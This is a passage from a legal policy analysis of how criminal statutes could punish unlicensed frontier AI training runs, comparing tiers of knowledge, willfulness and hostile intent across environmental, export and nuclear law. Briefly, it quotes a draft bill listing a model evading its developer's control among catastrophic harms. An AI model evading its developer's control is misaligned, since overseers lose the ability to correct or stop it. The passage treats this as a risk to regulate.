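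But 15 years is a long sentence for recklessness that injures nobody. The Model Penal Code makes reckless endangerment a misdemeanor, and federal law caps the sentence for involuntary manslaughter, in which someone dies, at eight years. Congress also meant the hazardous-waste felony to be narrow. According to a Senate report that the Eleventh Circuit quoted in Hansen's case, it was meant for the "occasional case" of a defendant who showed no respect for human life, not for difficult business judgments. Deciding whether a model is safe enough to keep training can be a difficult judgment even for people trying to be careful.

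The third option is to define the catastrophe. The July draft of the FRONTIER Act in the U.S. House of Representatives does this, although it uses the definition for reporting duties and emergency orders and not for a crime of endangerment. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to either of these results in a single incident:

- death or serious injury to more than 50 people
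- more than $1 billion in damage to property, or loss of it.

The incident must also involve the model doing one of several listed things, such as giving help that is not publicly available with a biological, chemical, nuclear, radiological or cyber weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

The bill also usefully defines an "imminent catastrophic risk" as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", so only the risk itself has to be near. A model that could help someone make a virus arguably poses a present risk even if an attack is years away.

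The definition would still need changes to support a felony. A risk can be "foreseeable" even if the defendant did not foresee it, so the statute would have to require actual knowledge. The $1 billion alternative does not obviously belong in an offense about endangering people. The single-incident rule would exclude a model that helped hundreds of criminals kill one person each. Any fixed number also creates odd results, since a known risk to 51 people would count but a known risk to 50 would not.

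The table compares how the versions apply to two executives who knowingly continue an unlicensed run, assuming the danger arises in one of the ways the FRONTIER Act lists.

| Wording of the offense | Believes there is a 1% chance of 1,000 deaths | Believes the model will very probably kill one person soon |
|---|---|---|
| Knows of imminent danger (Clean Water Act) | Probably not guilty | Guilty |
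| Knows of a substantial risk | Depends on whether the size of the harm counts | Guilty |
| Recklessly disregards a substantial risk | Guilty if the risk is substantial and unjustifiable | Guilty |
| Knows of a catastrophic risk (FRONTIER Act definition) | Guilty if a 1% risk is "material" | Not guilty |

The best version for a training license would probably combine two of these. It would punish a developer who knows that the run or the resulting model creates a substantial risk of death or serious injury, and it would tell jurors to weigh both the probability of harm and the number of people at risk. The FRONTIER Act's figure of more than 50 people could then serve as an example of a harm so large that a small probability is enough. Keeping the knowledge requirement would make the long sentence easier to justify.

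### Safety tests as evidence

A developer's own tests would often be the best evidence of what it knew. In Hansen's case, the mercury tests helped prove both that workers were in danger and that managers knew it. The day-40 report in variant (e) could serve the same purposes if prosecutors could show that the executive had read it.

To show that a model was dangerous, prosecutors would need evidence about security and release plans as well as a test of the model's abilities. A model that can help make a virus is less dangerous if it stays on a secure computer than if anyone can download it. The test would be more persuasive if the company had decided in advance what result it would consider dangerous. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to publish how they set such thresholds and to assess each model against them. A reassuring result could help the defense, since it would suggest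 that the executive honestly believed the model was safe, even if the test had missed something.

Requiring knowledge can discourage careful testing, because the results may give prosecutors evidence against the company. If it had tested nothing, it might truthfully have said that it did not know. Taylor's case in Georgia gives safety researchers reason to worry. He warned his superiors in writing about severe safety problems and recommended closing the plant or rebuilding part of it. The court cited one of his warnings as evidence against him, and he received a longer sentence than the chief executive he had sent it to.

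Defenders of the offense can reply that it punishes continuing an unlicensed run after a bad result, not testing. A developer with a license could not commit it by testing, and an unlicensed developer could avoid most of the risk by stopping. Taylor kept working at the plant and helped run it while the violations continued. But this reply is less comforting to engineers and middle managers who find a danger and cannot stop the run. The law could limit the offense to people with authority over training and protect employees who report the danger to the regulator.

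Mandatory testing would also reduce the advantage of ignorance. If the law required tests at fixed points during every large run, skipping one would itself be a violation. In *Protex*, state inspectors took soil samples in 1984 and 1985 but never gave the company the results, although the law required them to. Saffels held that this was no defense, because Protex had its own duty to make sure it was following the law. But a developer that is already hiding an unlicensed run may ignore a testing rule too.

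The proof rule on avoiding information helps prove that some of these developers knew of the danger. If an executive canceled the second half of a test because the first half looked alarming, a jury could infer that she knew what the second half would show. The rule would do much less against a company that had never planned any tests, since failing to test is different from taking active steps to avoid learning the results.

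A limited immunity would deal with the problem more directly. The law could bar prosecutors from using a test result to prove knowing endangerment if the developer paused the run and sent the result to the regulator within, say, 72 hours. The developer would remain liable for training without a license, but its tests would expose it to the 15-year felony only if it ignored the results.

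## Felonies for willful violations and for hostile purpose

Under the Clean Water Act, a person who knows what they are discharging can go to prison even if they don't know the discharge is illegal. The main criminal provisions of export and atomic energy law apply only to willful violators, who know they are breaking the law. Their maximum sentences are longer, and under the Atomic Energy Act a violator who intends to injure the United States or help a foreign nation can go to prison for life.

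### The single criminal tier in export law

Section 4819(b) of Title 50 of the U.S. Code makes it a crime to willfully violate, or attempt or conspire to violate, the export control statute, its regulations or a license. The maximum fine is $1 million, and an individual can also receive up to 20 years in prison. The statute has no lesser crime, so an exporter who knows what is in a crate and where it is going, but not that the law restricts the shipment, faces only civil penalties.

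Jurors who doubt that an executive knew she was breaking the law therefore cannot convict her of a lesser export crime, whereas Pruett's jury could convict him of negligence under the Clean Water Act. Prosecutors can reduce the risk of a complete acquittal by adding other charges, such as lying to a federal agency.

A $1 million fine would be about 0.3% of the cost of the training run in the running example. Forfeiture could cost the developer far more. A convicted exporter loses the exported item or technology, the gross proceeds, and any property it used to commit the violation. Under similar wording, an unlicensed developer could lose the model and any chips it owned. At an illustrative $30,000 each, 100,000 chips would be worth $3 billion. A court might not let the government take them all. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), the Supreme Court held that taking $357,144 from a traveler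 was unconstitutionally excessive when his only crime was failing to report that he was carrying it abroad.

The Commerce Department can also bar a convicted exporter from exporting for up to ten years. The equivalent for a developer would be a ban on holding a training license.

### The tier for knowing violations that Congress dropped

Export law used to have two criminal tiers. The Export Administration Act of 1979, as it stood in the U.S. Code's *Violations* (2015), punished knowing violations with up to five years in prison and a fine of $50,000 or five times the value of the exports, whichever was greater. The maximum prison term rose to ten years for a person who acted willfully and knew the goods would go to or benefit a country subject to certain controls. For a company in this higher tier, the maximum fine was $1 million or five times the value of the exports. If a training law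 applied that formula to the cost of a run, the maximum fine in the running example would be $1.5 billion.

Until 1985, prosecutors using the higher tier had to prove that the defendant knew a restricted country would benefit. Congress then allowed them to prove instead that the defendant knew the destination, which is often easier because shipping papers list it. Similarly, in an AI case, it would be easier to prove that an executive knew a model's weights were going to a server in a particular country than that she knew who would benefit.

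After the 1979 act lapsed in 2001, presidents kept the export regulations in force under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a law mainly used for economic sanctions. Violators faced the penalties of that law, which punished only willful violations. A government fact sheet, *The Export Enforcement Act of 2007*, warned that the complicated mix of legal authorities sometimes made prosecutors reluctant to bring charges. The administration wanted to revive the 1979 act with larger fines, but Congress amended the emergency law instead. The *International Emergency Economic Powers Enhancement Act* (2007) set the maximum penalties for a willful violation at a $1 million fine and 20 years in prison.

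When sponsors introduced the current export statute in the U.S. Congress in February 2018, the bill still had both tiers, with up to five years in prison for knowing violations and ten for willful ones. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *HR 5040 Section by Section* (2018) described the bill's penalties as consistent with current law, although the emergency law then allowed 20 years. In April, a substitute text in the U.S. House of Representatives (2018) removed the knowing tier and raised the maximum for willful violations to 20 years. The new wording follows the 2007 amendment almost exactly.

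The drafters most likely made the change to keep the penalties already in use. Fergusson, Kerr and Casey (2021) report in *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* that the 2018 law kept the same criminal penalties as the emergency law. The committee approved the substitute by voice vote, together with three unrelated bills. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Export Control Reform Act of 2018* (2018), members who spoke about the bill raised subjects such as state sponsors of terrorism, biotechnology and the loss of manufacturing know-how. Congress does not appear to have decided that punishing knowing violations was unfair, so the current statute is weak evidence against including a tier for them in a training law.

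### What a willful violator must know

To convict someone of a willful violation, the U.S. Supreme Court has required proof of more legal knowledge under some statutes than others, and its strictest requirement came in tax law. John Cheek, an airline pilot, stopped filing tax returns after attending meetings of people who considered the income tax invalid. In *Cheek v. United States* (1991), the Court defined willfulness as the intentional violation of a known legal duty. Jurors therefore had to acquit Cheek if he sincerely believed that wages were not taxable income, even if the belief was unreasonable. His belief that the tax was unconstitutional was no defense, because it showed that he knew of the duty and disagreed with it. At his retrial, a second jury convicted him.

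*Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994) involved a gambler who owed a Nevada casino $160,000. He brought $100,000 in cash, but the casino told him it would have to report a cash payment above $10,000. Banks had the same duty, so he went from one to another buying cashier's checks for slightly less than $10,000 each. The Court held 5–4 that prosecutors had to prove he knew that splitting up transactions this way was illegal. Proving that he knew about the reports and wanted to avoid them was not enough. Later that year, Congress removed the willfulness requirement for this offense.

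In *Bryan*, the case about an unlicensed gun dealer, the Court required only that the defendant know his conduct was unlawful. It limited *Cheek* and *Ratzlaf* to highly technical statutes that might trap people whose conduct seemed innocent. Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting, objected that the majority had not made clear which law a defendant must know he is breaking. For example, someone might sell guns knowing only that he was violating a local rule about street trading.

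A developer would probably argue for the stricter standard, because counting rules for compute may be as technical as tax law and running a data center is ordinarily lawful. But *Bryan* also involved doing business without a license, and courts have repeatedly applied it to export and sanctions cases. In *United States v. Mousavi* (2010), the Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction of a man who had agreed to advise a Kuwaiti company on business in Iran. Prosecutors had to prove that he knew his conduct was unlawful, but not that he knew he could have applied for a license.

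John Reece Roth, a retired University of Tennessee professor, had worked on plasma devices for military drones. He gave foreign graduate students access to controlled data and carried some of it to China. He argued that exporting it without a license was a crime only if he knew it was on the US Munitions List, the government's list of military items. The Sixth Circuit rejected that argument in *USA v. John Roth, et al* (2011). It also upheld the trial judge's refusal to tell jurors that ignorance of the law was a separate defense, according to FindLaw's *US v. Roth* (2011). Burns (2011) noted that four other appeals courts already agreed that a defendant need not know the item was on the list, while the Eighth Circuit appeared to have required that knowledge.

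In *United States v. Brian Bishop* (2014), the Fourth Circuit applied the same rule to an American diplomat in Jordan who had tried to ship ammunition there with his household goods. Prosecutors may not have to show how a defendant learned that an export was illegal, according to a Third Circuit decision quoted in Arent Fox's *ITAR Criminal Violations*.

Under these rulings, an executive who trained a model without government approval, knowing she needed it, would be acting willfully even if she could not name the statute or the agency. She would not be acting willfully if she sincerely misread the law. For example, if she knew that a model's total exceeded 10^26 operations but wrongly believed that the law did not count reinforcement learning, she might be guilty only of a knowing violation. To avoid the problem Scalia identified, a training statute could define willfulness as knowing that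 the law forbids a run of that size without government permission.

### Proving willfulness

People seldom record their intent to break the law, so prosecutors usually rely on warnings the defendant received and on attempts to hide what happened. Bryan used other people to buy guns for him and promised to file off the serial numbers. The export control officer at Roth's university had told him that his project was subject to the rules.

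Chip-design cases show the same pattern. Cadence Design Systems, a California company, sells chip-design software and hardware. According to the Justice Department's *United States v. Cadence Design Systems, Inc* (2025), the company and its Chinese subsidiary exported design tools at least 59 times to a customer called CSCC. The name was an alias for the National University of Defense Technology, a Chinese military university on a US export blacklist. Free Malaysia Today's *Cadence to plead guilty and pay US$140mil to US for China sales* (2025) reports that some employees in China knew this. Prosecutors said the head of sales there had told colleagues to write the university's real name only in Chinese characters because the subject was too sensitive.

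In July 2025 Cadence agreed to plead guilty to one count of conspiracy, and Free Malaysia Today reported an expected sentence of three years' probation. The company agreed to pay more than $140.6 million in all. That included a $95 million civil penalty, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Cadence Design Systems to Pay $95 Million Penalty to BIS* (2025). Employees of a foreign subsidiary had exposed the whole company to criminal liability. An AI developer could face similar liability if staff in one office hid the size of a training run from headquarters.

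In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty in a case about exporting and attempting to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia AI chips. Prosecutors said the defendants had falsified shipping papers to hide what the goods were and where they were going. In a related case, prosecutors said workers replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fictitious company. Such concealment suggests that the people involved did not believe the shipments were legal.

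An unlicensed developer might leave similar evidence by splitting one run among several shell companies or renaming it in the accounts. A memo from the company's lawyers would be even more direct evidence, although the confidentiality of legal advice might keep it from prosecutors. An executive could tell her lawyers not to send her such memos, but deliberately avoiding the truth is a risky defense. In 2018, the Second Circuit upheld Mark Henry's conviction for violating arms export law after he challenged the trial judge's jury instructions on both willfulness and "conscious avoidance".

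McGuireWoods' *Violations of the ITAR, EAR or OFAC Regulations* (2014) describes self-disclosure as one of the best ways to show that a violation was not willful. It adds that the Justice Department had a policy of not prosecuting companies that made complete voluntary disclosures, but that this did not protect individuals. Under a similar policy for AI training, an executive and her company might disagree about whether to report an unlicensed run.

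### Operating without a nuclear license

The Atomic Energy Act is the closest of the three model statutes to a law on training licenses. It forbids people to build, own or operate a reactor without a license, even if the reactor never harms anyone. It also restricts dealings in special nuclear material, such as plutonium and enriched uranium. Section 2272(a) of Title 42 of the U.S. Code punishes willful violations of either rule with up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to $10,000, or both. If the violator intended to injure the United States or to secure an advantage for any foreign nation, the maximum is life in prison. Before 1969, the maximum was five years for a willful violation and death for one committed with either of those intentions.

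Section 2273 covers willful violations of most other parts of the act and of many safety regulations. It sets a maximum of two years in prison, or 20 if the violator had the same hostile or foreign purpose. The fines are very low, at $5,000 and $20,000, although the general statute on fines can raise them.

Congress later added offenses aimed at individuals. Since 1980, directors, officers and employees of companies that build reactors or supply their parts have faced up to two years in prison for a knowing and willful violation that significantly impairs a basic safety component, such as the system that shuts the reactor down. They can be guilty even if someone discovers the defect before it impairs the component, as long as it could have done so. Companies must post the rule prominently at their construction sites. A similar offense from 1988 covers people who work for certain Energy Department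 contractors and violate nuclear safety rules, if the violation causes a nuclear accident or would have caused one had nobody noticed it.

A training law could copy this approach for engineers who disable a required safeguard. Prosecutors would not have to wait for a disaster, because they would only need to show that the safeguard could have failed. Posting the rule where engineers work would also help prove that they knew about it.

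### Helping a foreign nation

The words "any foreign nation" include friendly ones. In *Gorin v. United States* (1941), the Supreme Court interpreted similar language in the Espionage Act and refused to distinguish between allies and enemies, partly because an ally can become an enemy. Under the same wording, a developer that trained a model for the British health service without a license might face life in prison, because it would clearly intend to give a foreign nation an advantage, even though its purpose was harmless.

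Prosecutors used the provision in a civilian technology case in 2016, when they accused Allen Ho, an American nuclear engineer, of recruiting US experts to help a Chinese state-owned power company without the required authorization, intending to secure an advantage for China. That intent raises the maximum sentence from ten years to life, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Violations* (2025). Ho pleaded guilty to conspiracy in 2017, and the judge sentenced him to two years. The gap suggests that a maximum of life is a poor guide to what a court will consider appropriate for work on power plants.

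A training law could avoid much of this problem by naming the countries it covers, such as China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, and by requiring an intent to strengthen their military or intelligence services. The list would need regular updating. It would also miss a developer who wanted to help a terrorist group, so the separate wording about intent to injure the United States would still be useful.

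Section 2274 punishes people who reveal Restricted Data, a category of secret information about nuclear weapons and material. A person who does so with intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation can receive life in prison. A lower tier, for people whose purpose is harder to prove, has a maximum of ten years and requires only "reason to believe" that someone would use the data in that way. It covers people who wanted money and did not care about the consequences.

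The case of Pedro Leonardo Mascheroni, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos National Laboratory, shows how the tiers can work together. He offered nuclear weapons information to an undercover FBI agent posing as a Venezuelan official. The indictment alleged that he intended to help Venezuela, but in his 2013 plea agreement he admitted only that he had reason to believe the data would give Venezuela an advantage. The judge sentenced him to five years.

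The Economic Espionage Act has an intermediate standard. Its maximum prison sentence for stealing trade secrets is 10 years, or 15 if the thief intends or knows that the theft will benefit a foreign government. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of both offenses for taking documents about the company's AI chips and data centers.

The table compares the three standards for executives who willfully continue an unlicensed run that a hostile state is secretly funding.

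| The executive | Intent to help | Intends or knows it will help | Reason to believe it will help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the state to have the model | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
| Wants only the money, but knows the state will get the model | Depends on whether jurors infer intent | Guilty | Guilty |
| Ignores clear signs of who the funder is | Probably not guilty | Guilty only if jurors find that she knew | Probably guilty |

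Knowledge, the middle standard, seems best for a long prison sentence. An executive who knows that a hostile army will receive the model has made much the same choice as one who hopes it will. "Reason to believe" comes close to negligence if courts ask only what a sensible person would have concluded, and would suit a lower maximum sentence.

### Atomic weapons

Until 2004, section 2272 punished the illegal manufacture or possession of atomic weapons the same way as other willful violations. Congress then moved these crimes to a new subsection, 2272(b), with a minimum of 25 years in prison and a maximum of life. The minimum is 30 years if the violator uses an atomic weapon or possesses one and threatens to use it. A violation that kills someone carries a mandatory life sentence.

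The new subsection mentions no mental state, but it punishes violations of section 2122, which makes it a crime to "knowingly participate in the development of" an atomic weapon, or to make, acquire or use one. It is less clear whether "knowingly" also applies to making, acquiring or using the weapon. Given the 25-year prison sentence, a court following *Staples* would almost certainly require proof that the defendant knew the object was an atomic weapon.

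In 2004, Congress stopped requiring willfulness for its gravest offense, building an atomic bomb. The change does defendants little harm, since nobody builds an atomic bomb believing it is lawful. But a developer could start a training run without realizing it is illegal, so the 2004 change is a poor precedent for imposing long sentences without proof that the developer knew the law.

### False statements at Davis-Besse

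Prosecutors did not bring charges under the Atomic Energy Act in one of the best-known criminal cases about reactor safety. In 2001 the NRC, concerned about cracks in the nozzles that pass through the lids of some reactors, asked operators about their inspections. FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary, which ran the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, misled the agency about how complete its past inspections had been. Deposits of boric acid had hidden parts of the lid. The NRC let the reactor run until February 2002, several weeks longer than it had wanted. Workers then found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the reactor's cooling water.

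The company had a license, so it had not committed the crime of operating without one. Proving that anyone had willfully run a reactor with a hole in its lid would also have been hard, because apparently nobody had known the hole was there. Prosecutors instead charged false statements and concealment under section 1001 of Title 18, which required them to prove only what people knew about the inspections when describing them to the agency.

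The company admitted in 2006 that its employees had knowingly misled the NRC. It paid $28 million under an agreement that let it avoid a conviction. Juries convicted David Geisen, an engineering manager, and Andrew Siemaszko, an engineer, but acquitted a contractor. The judge sentenced both men to probation, with four months of home confinement for Geisen.

The NRC also tried to impose a five-year industry ban on Geisen, but failed. The trial judge had allowed jurors to convict him if he had deliberately avoided learning the truth, but the agency's rule required actual knowledge. In 2009 a majority of the licensing board found that the agency's staff had not proved actual knowledge, even though the board used a lower standard of proof than the jury. A training law should therefore use the same definition of knowledge for its criminal penalties and for any industry ban.

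A licensed AI developer could tell a similar lie to avoid a pause in training, assuring the regulator that it had tested every saved version of a model when it had skipped several. Section 1001 requires willfulness too, and since 2014 the Justice Department has accepted that this means knowing the lie was unlawful. That requirement rarely helps the defendant, because jurors will not easily believe that an engineer thought it was legal to deceive a safety regulator.

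### The willful executive and the hostile one

The table shows the maximum prison term the executive in variants (c), (d) and (f) of the running example would face for a first offense if a training law copied the tiers of an existing or former statute. She knows the size of the run in all three, but in (c) she does not know that it is unlawful. The terms shown are for cases in which she does not knowingly endanger anyone.

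| Statute copied | (c) Knowing | (d) Willful | (f) Willful, to help a hostile state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Water Act | 3 years | 3 years | 3 years |
| Export Administration Act of 1979 | 5 years | 5 years | 10 years |
| Current export statute | Civil penalty only | 20 years | 20 years |
| Atomic Energy Act, section 2272(a) | Civil penalty only | 10 years | Life |

The current export statute distinguishes most sharply between the first two executives and treats the last two the same. A judge could still give the hostile executive a longer sentence within the 20-year limit. The 1979 act treats (c) and (d) alike because its higher tier also required knowledge that a restricted country would receive or benefit from the goods.

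Prosecutors in variant (f) would not have to prove that the hostile state received the model. Under the Atomic Energy Act's approach, the crime would be complete when the executive trained the model with a hostile purpose, so investigators could arrest her before she sent the weights abroad. Prosecutors would still need evidence of her purpose, perhaps from intercepted messages that intelligence agencies would be reluctant to reveal in court. If prosecutors could not use the messages, they could charge her with the ordinary willful offense instead.

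### Whether a new licensing law should require knowledge of the law

The main argument for requiring willfulness is that companies deserve fair warning when a new law forbids something they had been doing freely. In *Lambert v. California* (1957), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Los Angeles woman who had failed to register with the police as a convicted felon. She had not known of the duty, and nothing in her circumstances would have prompted her to ask about it. Courts have rarely extended that ruling, and a frontier developer has far more reason to ask about its legal duties. But a small company would have a stronger claim to the same protection if it improved someone else's model without knowing that the compute used to train the original counted toward its own total.

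Requiring willfulness would also protect developers who honestly misread unclear rules. Disputes are likely over whether a training total includes failed runs, or the computation one model uses to write training data for another. A developer who chose a plausible but mistaken interpretation would owe a civil penalty, and nobody would go to prison.

On the other hand, the requirement would reward people for not learning the rules. A company could also shop for a law firm willing to write that its training run needed no license, and its executives could then claim to have relied on that advice. Jurors might not believe them, but prosecutors would have to disprove the claim beyond a reasonable doubt. Congress evidently found such a burden too heavy after *Ratzlaf*.

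Few frontier executives would be unaware of the law, so the requirement might mainly give those who knew it something to dispute at trial.

The regulator could prevent many of these disputes by sending a letter to every company that buys or rents enough chips for a run above the threshold. The 2018 export bill, as introduced, allowed the Commerce Department to tell people individually that an activity needed a license, but stated that not receiving a notice was no excuse. An executive who signed for the letter could hardly claim ignorance later. Cloud providers could deliver it before a customer's first large job.

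Notices would make willfulness easier to prove but would not reach developers who had hidden their purchases. A training law should therefore keep a felony for knowing violations, with a maximum sentence near the Clean Water Act's three years, and reserve longer sentences for willful ones. Jurors who doubted that an executive knew the law could still convict her of knowingly exceeding the threshold without a license. During the first year, while developers were learning the rules, the law could limit prosecution to willful violations.

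## How prosecutors have used graded offenses

Congress sets the maximum penalty for each tier, but prosecutors choose which tier to charge, and most defendants plead guilty before a jury considers what they knew. The best evidence on how prosecutors choose comes from the Clean Water Act, which has several criminal tiers.

### Sentences and charges under the Clean Water Act

In *Prosecuting Individuals for Crimes Under the U.S. Clean Water Act*, Ozymy and Ozymy examined 2,728 prosecutions from EPA criminal investigations between 1983 and 2021. They read the agency's summary of each case and found 359 prosecutions of individuals for Clean Water Act crimes, with 467 defendants. Judges imposed a total of 241 years in prison, 909 years of probation and about $15.5 million in monetary penalties.

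The prison time averages about six months per defendant, but one case accounts for more than a fifth of it. David Turner and seven others ran a Florida labor camp that paid homeless workers in alcohol and crack cocaine and piped raw sewage into a creek. They received about 626 of the 2,893 total months, and their charges included conspiracy to distribute cocaine. Without those eight defendants, the average falls to about five months.

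Illegal discharges were the main crime in 267 of the 359 prosecutions, false statements in 61, damage to waterways or wetlands in 28, and tampering with monitoring equipment in two. These categories don't separate careless defendants from those who knew what they were doing, because they describe only what people did. *Illegal Discharge* (Ozymy and Jarrell, 2021), an earlier study, covered all 828 Clean Water Act prosecutions from 1983 to 2019, including those of companies. Penalties exceeded $1.2 billion, which suggests companies paid nearly all the money.

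For *Prosecutorial Discretion and Environmental Crime* (2014), David Uhlmann, a law professor who had led the Justice Department's Environmental Crimes Section, worked with 120 students to review court documents for 864 defendants whom prosecutors charged with pollution crimes between 2005 and 2010. Of the 307 charged under the Clean Water Act, 184 faced charges of knowing violations and 129 faced charges of negligent ones, with six defendants counted in both groups.

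Only 22 of the 307 defendants faced the Clean Water Act's false-statement charge. Prosecutors often prefer the general federal statute on false statements, which has a longer maximum sentence. Counting charges under both laws, 51 Clean Water Act defendants had made false statements or obstructed justice. The breakdown has no separate category for knowing endangerment. Uhlmann counted endangerment charges as cases of significant harm, and only 144 of the 864 defendants were in such cases, so even fewer must have faced endangerment charges.

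Prosecutors have recently brought few cases under section 1319. The Transactional Records Access Clearinghouse (TRAC), which obtains case records from the Justice Department, lists 12 prosecutions and nine convictions for part of fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025, but does not divide them by tier (TRAC's *33 USC Sec. 1319*). For environmental crimes of all kinds, TRAC counted 10 new prosecutions in January 2026 (*Environment Prosecutions for January 2026*, 2026) and 16 in March (*Environment Prosecutions for March 2026*, 2026), both more than 40% lower than a year earlier.

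Export prosecutions cannot be broken down in a similar way, because the current statute has only one criminal tier, which requires willfulness. A count of convictions would show how often prosecutors chose criminal charges over civil penalties, but not how they ranked violators by fault. For example, Applied Materials faced only a civil penalty, while Cadence faced one and also agreed to plead guilty.

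### Choosing between civil and criminal cases

Most polluters who break the law never face a criminal charge. In 2010 the EPA carried out about 21,000 inspections or evaluations and issued 1,802 final administrative penalty orders. The Justice Department filed 172 civil suits on its behalf, and prosecutors charged 157 defendants with crimes, according to Uhlmann.

Mental state explains less of this sorting than the statute suggests, because managers usually know what their plants release. Uhlmann's example is a facility that lacks legally required air-pollution controls. Its managers almost certainly know the equipment is missing, but the government typically seeks civil or administrative remedies, partly because it is often unclear how the rules apply. A regulator might do the same with a developer that knew the size of its training run but disputed whether failed restarts counted toward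 the total.

EPA guidance from 1994 directs criminal investigators toward cases that combine significant harm with culpable conduct, such as repeated violations, concealment or tampering. Solow and Sarachan (2002) point out in *Criminal Negligence Prosecutions Under the Federal Clean Water Act* that this leaves little room for prosecuting mere negligence unless the harm is extraordinary. The Department of Justice's *Policy on Criminal Prosecutions for Environmental Violations* lists self-auditing and voluntary disclosure as mitigating factors. If prosecutors in AI cases adopted similar policies, a developer that found and reported its own counting error would have a good chance of staying in the civil tier.

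The government can also bring civil and criminal cases over the same conduct, which lawyers call parallel proceedings. In 2001 a maker of car lights pleaded guilty to seven negligence counts after releasing more than 1.5 million gallons of wastewater that killed over 100 tons of fish in Indiana's White River. Prosecutors filed the criminal charges together with a civil settlement.

An executive facing parallel civil and criminal cases may have to choose whether to answer questions under oath in the civil case. If she answers, prosecutors can use what she says. If she refuses, the Fifth Amendment protects her in the criminal case, but the civil court may hold her silence against her. Judges sometimes pause the civil case for this reason. In *United States v. Kordel* (1970), the Supreme Court allowed prosecutors to use answers from a civil case, but suggested that the result might differ if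 the government had sued solely to gather evidence for a prosecution.

Prosecutors can share evidence with civil regulators less freely than regulators can share it with them. They generally need a court order before they can give grand jury material to government lawyers working on a civil case. A conviction, however, usually prevents the defendant from disputing the same facts in the civil case. For unlicensed training, the regulator might first ask a court to stop the run, then wait to seek a civil penalty until prosecutors have decided whether to bring charges.

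### Pleading down from knowledge to negligence

Plea bargaining can move a case from one criminal tier to another. A prosecutor who has good evidence of a knowing violation but worries about proving it to a jury may offer to accept a guilty plea to negligence. The defendant avoids a felony record and the risk of a longer sentence, and the prosecutor avoids a trial. The judge must find that the facts support the plea, but evidence that the defendant acted knowingly is enough to support a plea to negligence.

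Solow and Sarachan, who had both also led the Environmental Crimes Section, studied 117 federal cases involving Clean Water Act negligence charges from 1987 to 2000. Guilty pleas completely resolved 104 of them. Solow and Sarachan described some as "compromise" cases, in which prosecutors accepted a misdemeanor plea in place of a felony. In others, negligence was an extra charge alongside felonies.

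Companies and their employees often ended up in different tiers. In 36 cases the company was guilty of a felony and an individual of a misdemeanor, and in seven the reverse was true. Those seven are surprising because a company is normally responsible for crimes its employees commit at work. An AI company might similarly accept a felony conviction to protect an executive, or offer evidence against her in return for a misdemeanor.

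Uhlmann examined what the 129 defendants charged with negligence between 2005 and 2010 had done.

| Conduct | Defendants |
|---|---|
| Intentional conduct that prosecutors charged as negligence | 62 |
| Negligence charged together with a knowing crime | 15 |
| Negligence that caused significant harm | 19 |
| Negligence accompanied by deception | 21 |
| Negligence with none of these features | 12 |

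Nearly half of these defendants had acted intentionally, so the number of negligence charges greatly overstates how often prosecutors pursue people for carelessness alone. The 12 defendants in the last row were about 4% of all Clean Water Act defendants. Seven of them apparently faced charges for ordinary negligence on a single day, and Uhlmann thought civil penalties might suit such cases better.

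Edward Hanousek's conviction over the Alaskan pipeline spill looks less like a pure negligence case given that prosecutors also accused him of conspiring to give the Coast Guard false information about the spill, although the jury acquitted him of that. His co-defendant, M. Paul Taylor, was convicted of two false-statement counts. After a reversal on appeal and a mistrial, he pleaded guilty to negligently discharging oil and received a fine and three years' probation.

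A misdemeanor plea can still lead to a long sentence. James Hong, who controlled a wastewater company in Virginia, refused employees' requests for filtering equipment. He received 36 months in prison for several negligence misdemeanors because the judge made some of the sentences consecutive. A training law should therefore state whether each day of a run is a separate offense. If each day counts separately, the careless executive in variant (b) could in theory face 60 years for a 60-day run.

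In later data from Uhlmann's project, defendants convicted at trial were more than twice as likely to go to prison as those who pleaded guilty. Differences between the cases may explain some of that gap, but the gap gives defendants a reason to accept a lesser charge even when they have a plausible defense.

### Uhlmann's aggravating factors

Uhlmann had proposed that prosecutors bring criminal charges only when at least one of four aggravating factors is present, and he created his database to see whether they already did so. The table shows how many of the 864 defendants were in cases with each factor.

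| Factor | Defendants | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Violations lasting or recurring beyond one day | 679 | 78% |
| Deceptive or misleading conduct | 545 | 63% |
| Operating outside the regulatory system | 287 | 33% |
| Significant harm to the environment or public health | 144 | 17% |

At least one factor was present for 96% of the defendants. The project's final figure, which covered 2005 to 2014, was 98%. Uhlmann concluded that prosecutors were using their discretion reasonably and were unlikely to charge violations with none of the factors.

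The evidence supports the second conclusion better than the first. Prosecutors do not publish the cases they decline, and civil settlements rarely reveal whether the aggravating factors were present, so the data cannot show how many polluters escaped prosecution in cases with the same factors. Uhlmann acknowledged this and expected that many civil cases also involved harm and repeated violations.

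The duration factor is also very broad, because anything longer than a day counts as repetitive. All six variants of the running example would qualify, including the one with the blameless developer. The finding is still strong without that factor. *Prosecutorial Discretion and Environmental Crime* (Uhlmann 2017) reports that 88% of the original defendants were in cases with at least one of the other three factors.

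Deception would probably be the most useful factor for distinguishing among unlicensed runs. A developer that splits a run among shell companies is hiding something, while the careful developer in variant (a) and the uninformed executive in variant (c) are not. Operating outside the regulatory system would be a less useful factor if it covered every unlicensed developer, but Uhlmann reserved it for those who deliberately avoid regulation altogether. That would exclude a company that held licenses for its other runs and miscounted one.

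### Whether prosecutors or the statute do the grading

Critics argue that the tiers in the statute matter little if prosecutors can choose freely among them. The same knowing discharge might lead to a warning, a fine, a misdemeanor or a felony. Defense lawyers complain that the outcome can depend on whether a civil inspector or a criminal investigator finds the violation first. A company's bad relationship with the agency may also matter. The EPA has procedures for sharing cases between its civil and criminal staff, but Uhlmann doubted that its ten regions applied them consistently. He later established a policy on coordinating civil and criminal cases while working at the agency, according to his GW Law CV.

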